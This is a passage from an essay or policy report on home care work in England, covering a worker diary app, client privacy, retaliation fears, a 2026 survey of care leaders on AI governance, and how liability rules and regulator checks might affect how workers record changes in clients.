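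The app worked less well as a measuring device. Satellite data showed where a worker was but not what she was doing, and were sometimes wrong, so the researchers had to ask workers to explain their locations. Workers also disagreed about what counted as extra. One reported little because she "just did everything I usually do", while another said the journal made her notice small unpaid tasks for the first time.

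Workers hoped the data would quickly improve their own jobs, while advocates wanted figures that would persuade legislators. One advocate thought campaigns needed both statistics and at least one person's story. Workers who found a problem in their data often could not change it alone.

All the workers chose to upload their data automatically once the app allowed it, probably because they trusted the organisation receiving it. They were much more careful about their clients' privacy. Privacy also limits the use of such a diary as evidence, because a note like "not herself today" on a worker's own phone is health information that the client never agreed to put there. A log of calls, times and replies would protect the worker nearly as well without describing the client.

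Some workers also feared retaliation. Agencies had told workers not to grow attached to clients or do extra things for them, and one worker said that "saying what we're doing extra might get a person fired." Each worker is at less risk when advocates combine data from many workers, but she can't use the combined data to defend herself in a dispute. For that, she needs a copy of the company's own record, including her note, the score and when anyone opened either.

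### Why providers hesitate

Providers have their own reasons to be wary of new duties. In autumn 2026 Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Care England and two partner organisations published a survey of 26 care leaders. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports that most used AI daily and felt at least somewhat confident with it, despite little formal training. The leaders named unclear and inconsistent governance requirements as the greatest obstacle, and many had written their own policies. Using AI also created new work, because somebody had to check its output for accuracy, bias and completeness.

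The 26 leaders are a small and probably enthusiastic group. The health department's September guidance describes many providers as still at an early stage with AI, and in *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 27 per cent of respondents used no care technology to deliver care. The leaders' answers are still informative, because people who already use AI know which rules they have trouble applying. The leaders asked for clearer rules, training and peer support. A fuller report, with findings from 20 interviews, is due later in 2026, according to Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders' experiences of using AI published*.

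Hoskins and van Ark (2025), in *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, attribute the limited use of AI in English care to financial instability, ethical concerns, an unprepared workforce and governance constraints. The Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* (2026) warns that providers in richer areas, with more clients who pay for themselves, are more likely to afford the best products and use them well. Costly duties could widen that gap if small companies gave up the software while large ones hired compliance staff. Lacey's contributors also warned that withholding AI may lead staff to use it unofficially, without any review.

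Strict liability for every missed note could make companies want fewer notes. If software processes everything workers write, a company can't easily claim that it could not have known what they reported. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to avoid lawsuits by replacing the free-text box with a list of tasks, and workers would then have nowhere to record observations such as "not herself today."

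Regulators could reduce that temptation by judging companies on how they respond to workers' concerns. CQC could ask to see 20 recent notes in which a worker had described a change in a client, and what happened after each. A company that had followed up 18 of them and could explain the other two would have a good answer even if one of those two clients went to hospital. A company with no such notes would have to explain why its workers had recorded no changes in thousands of visits.
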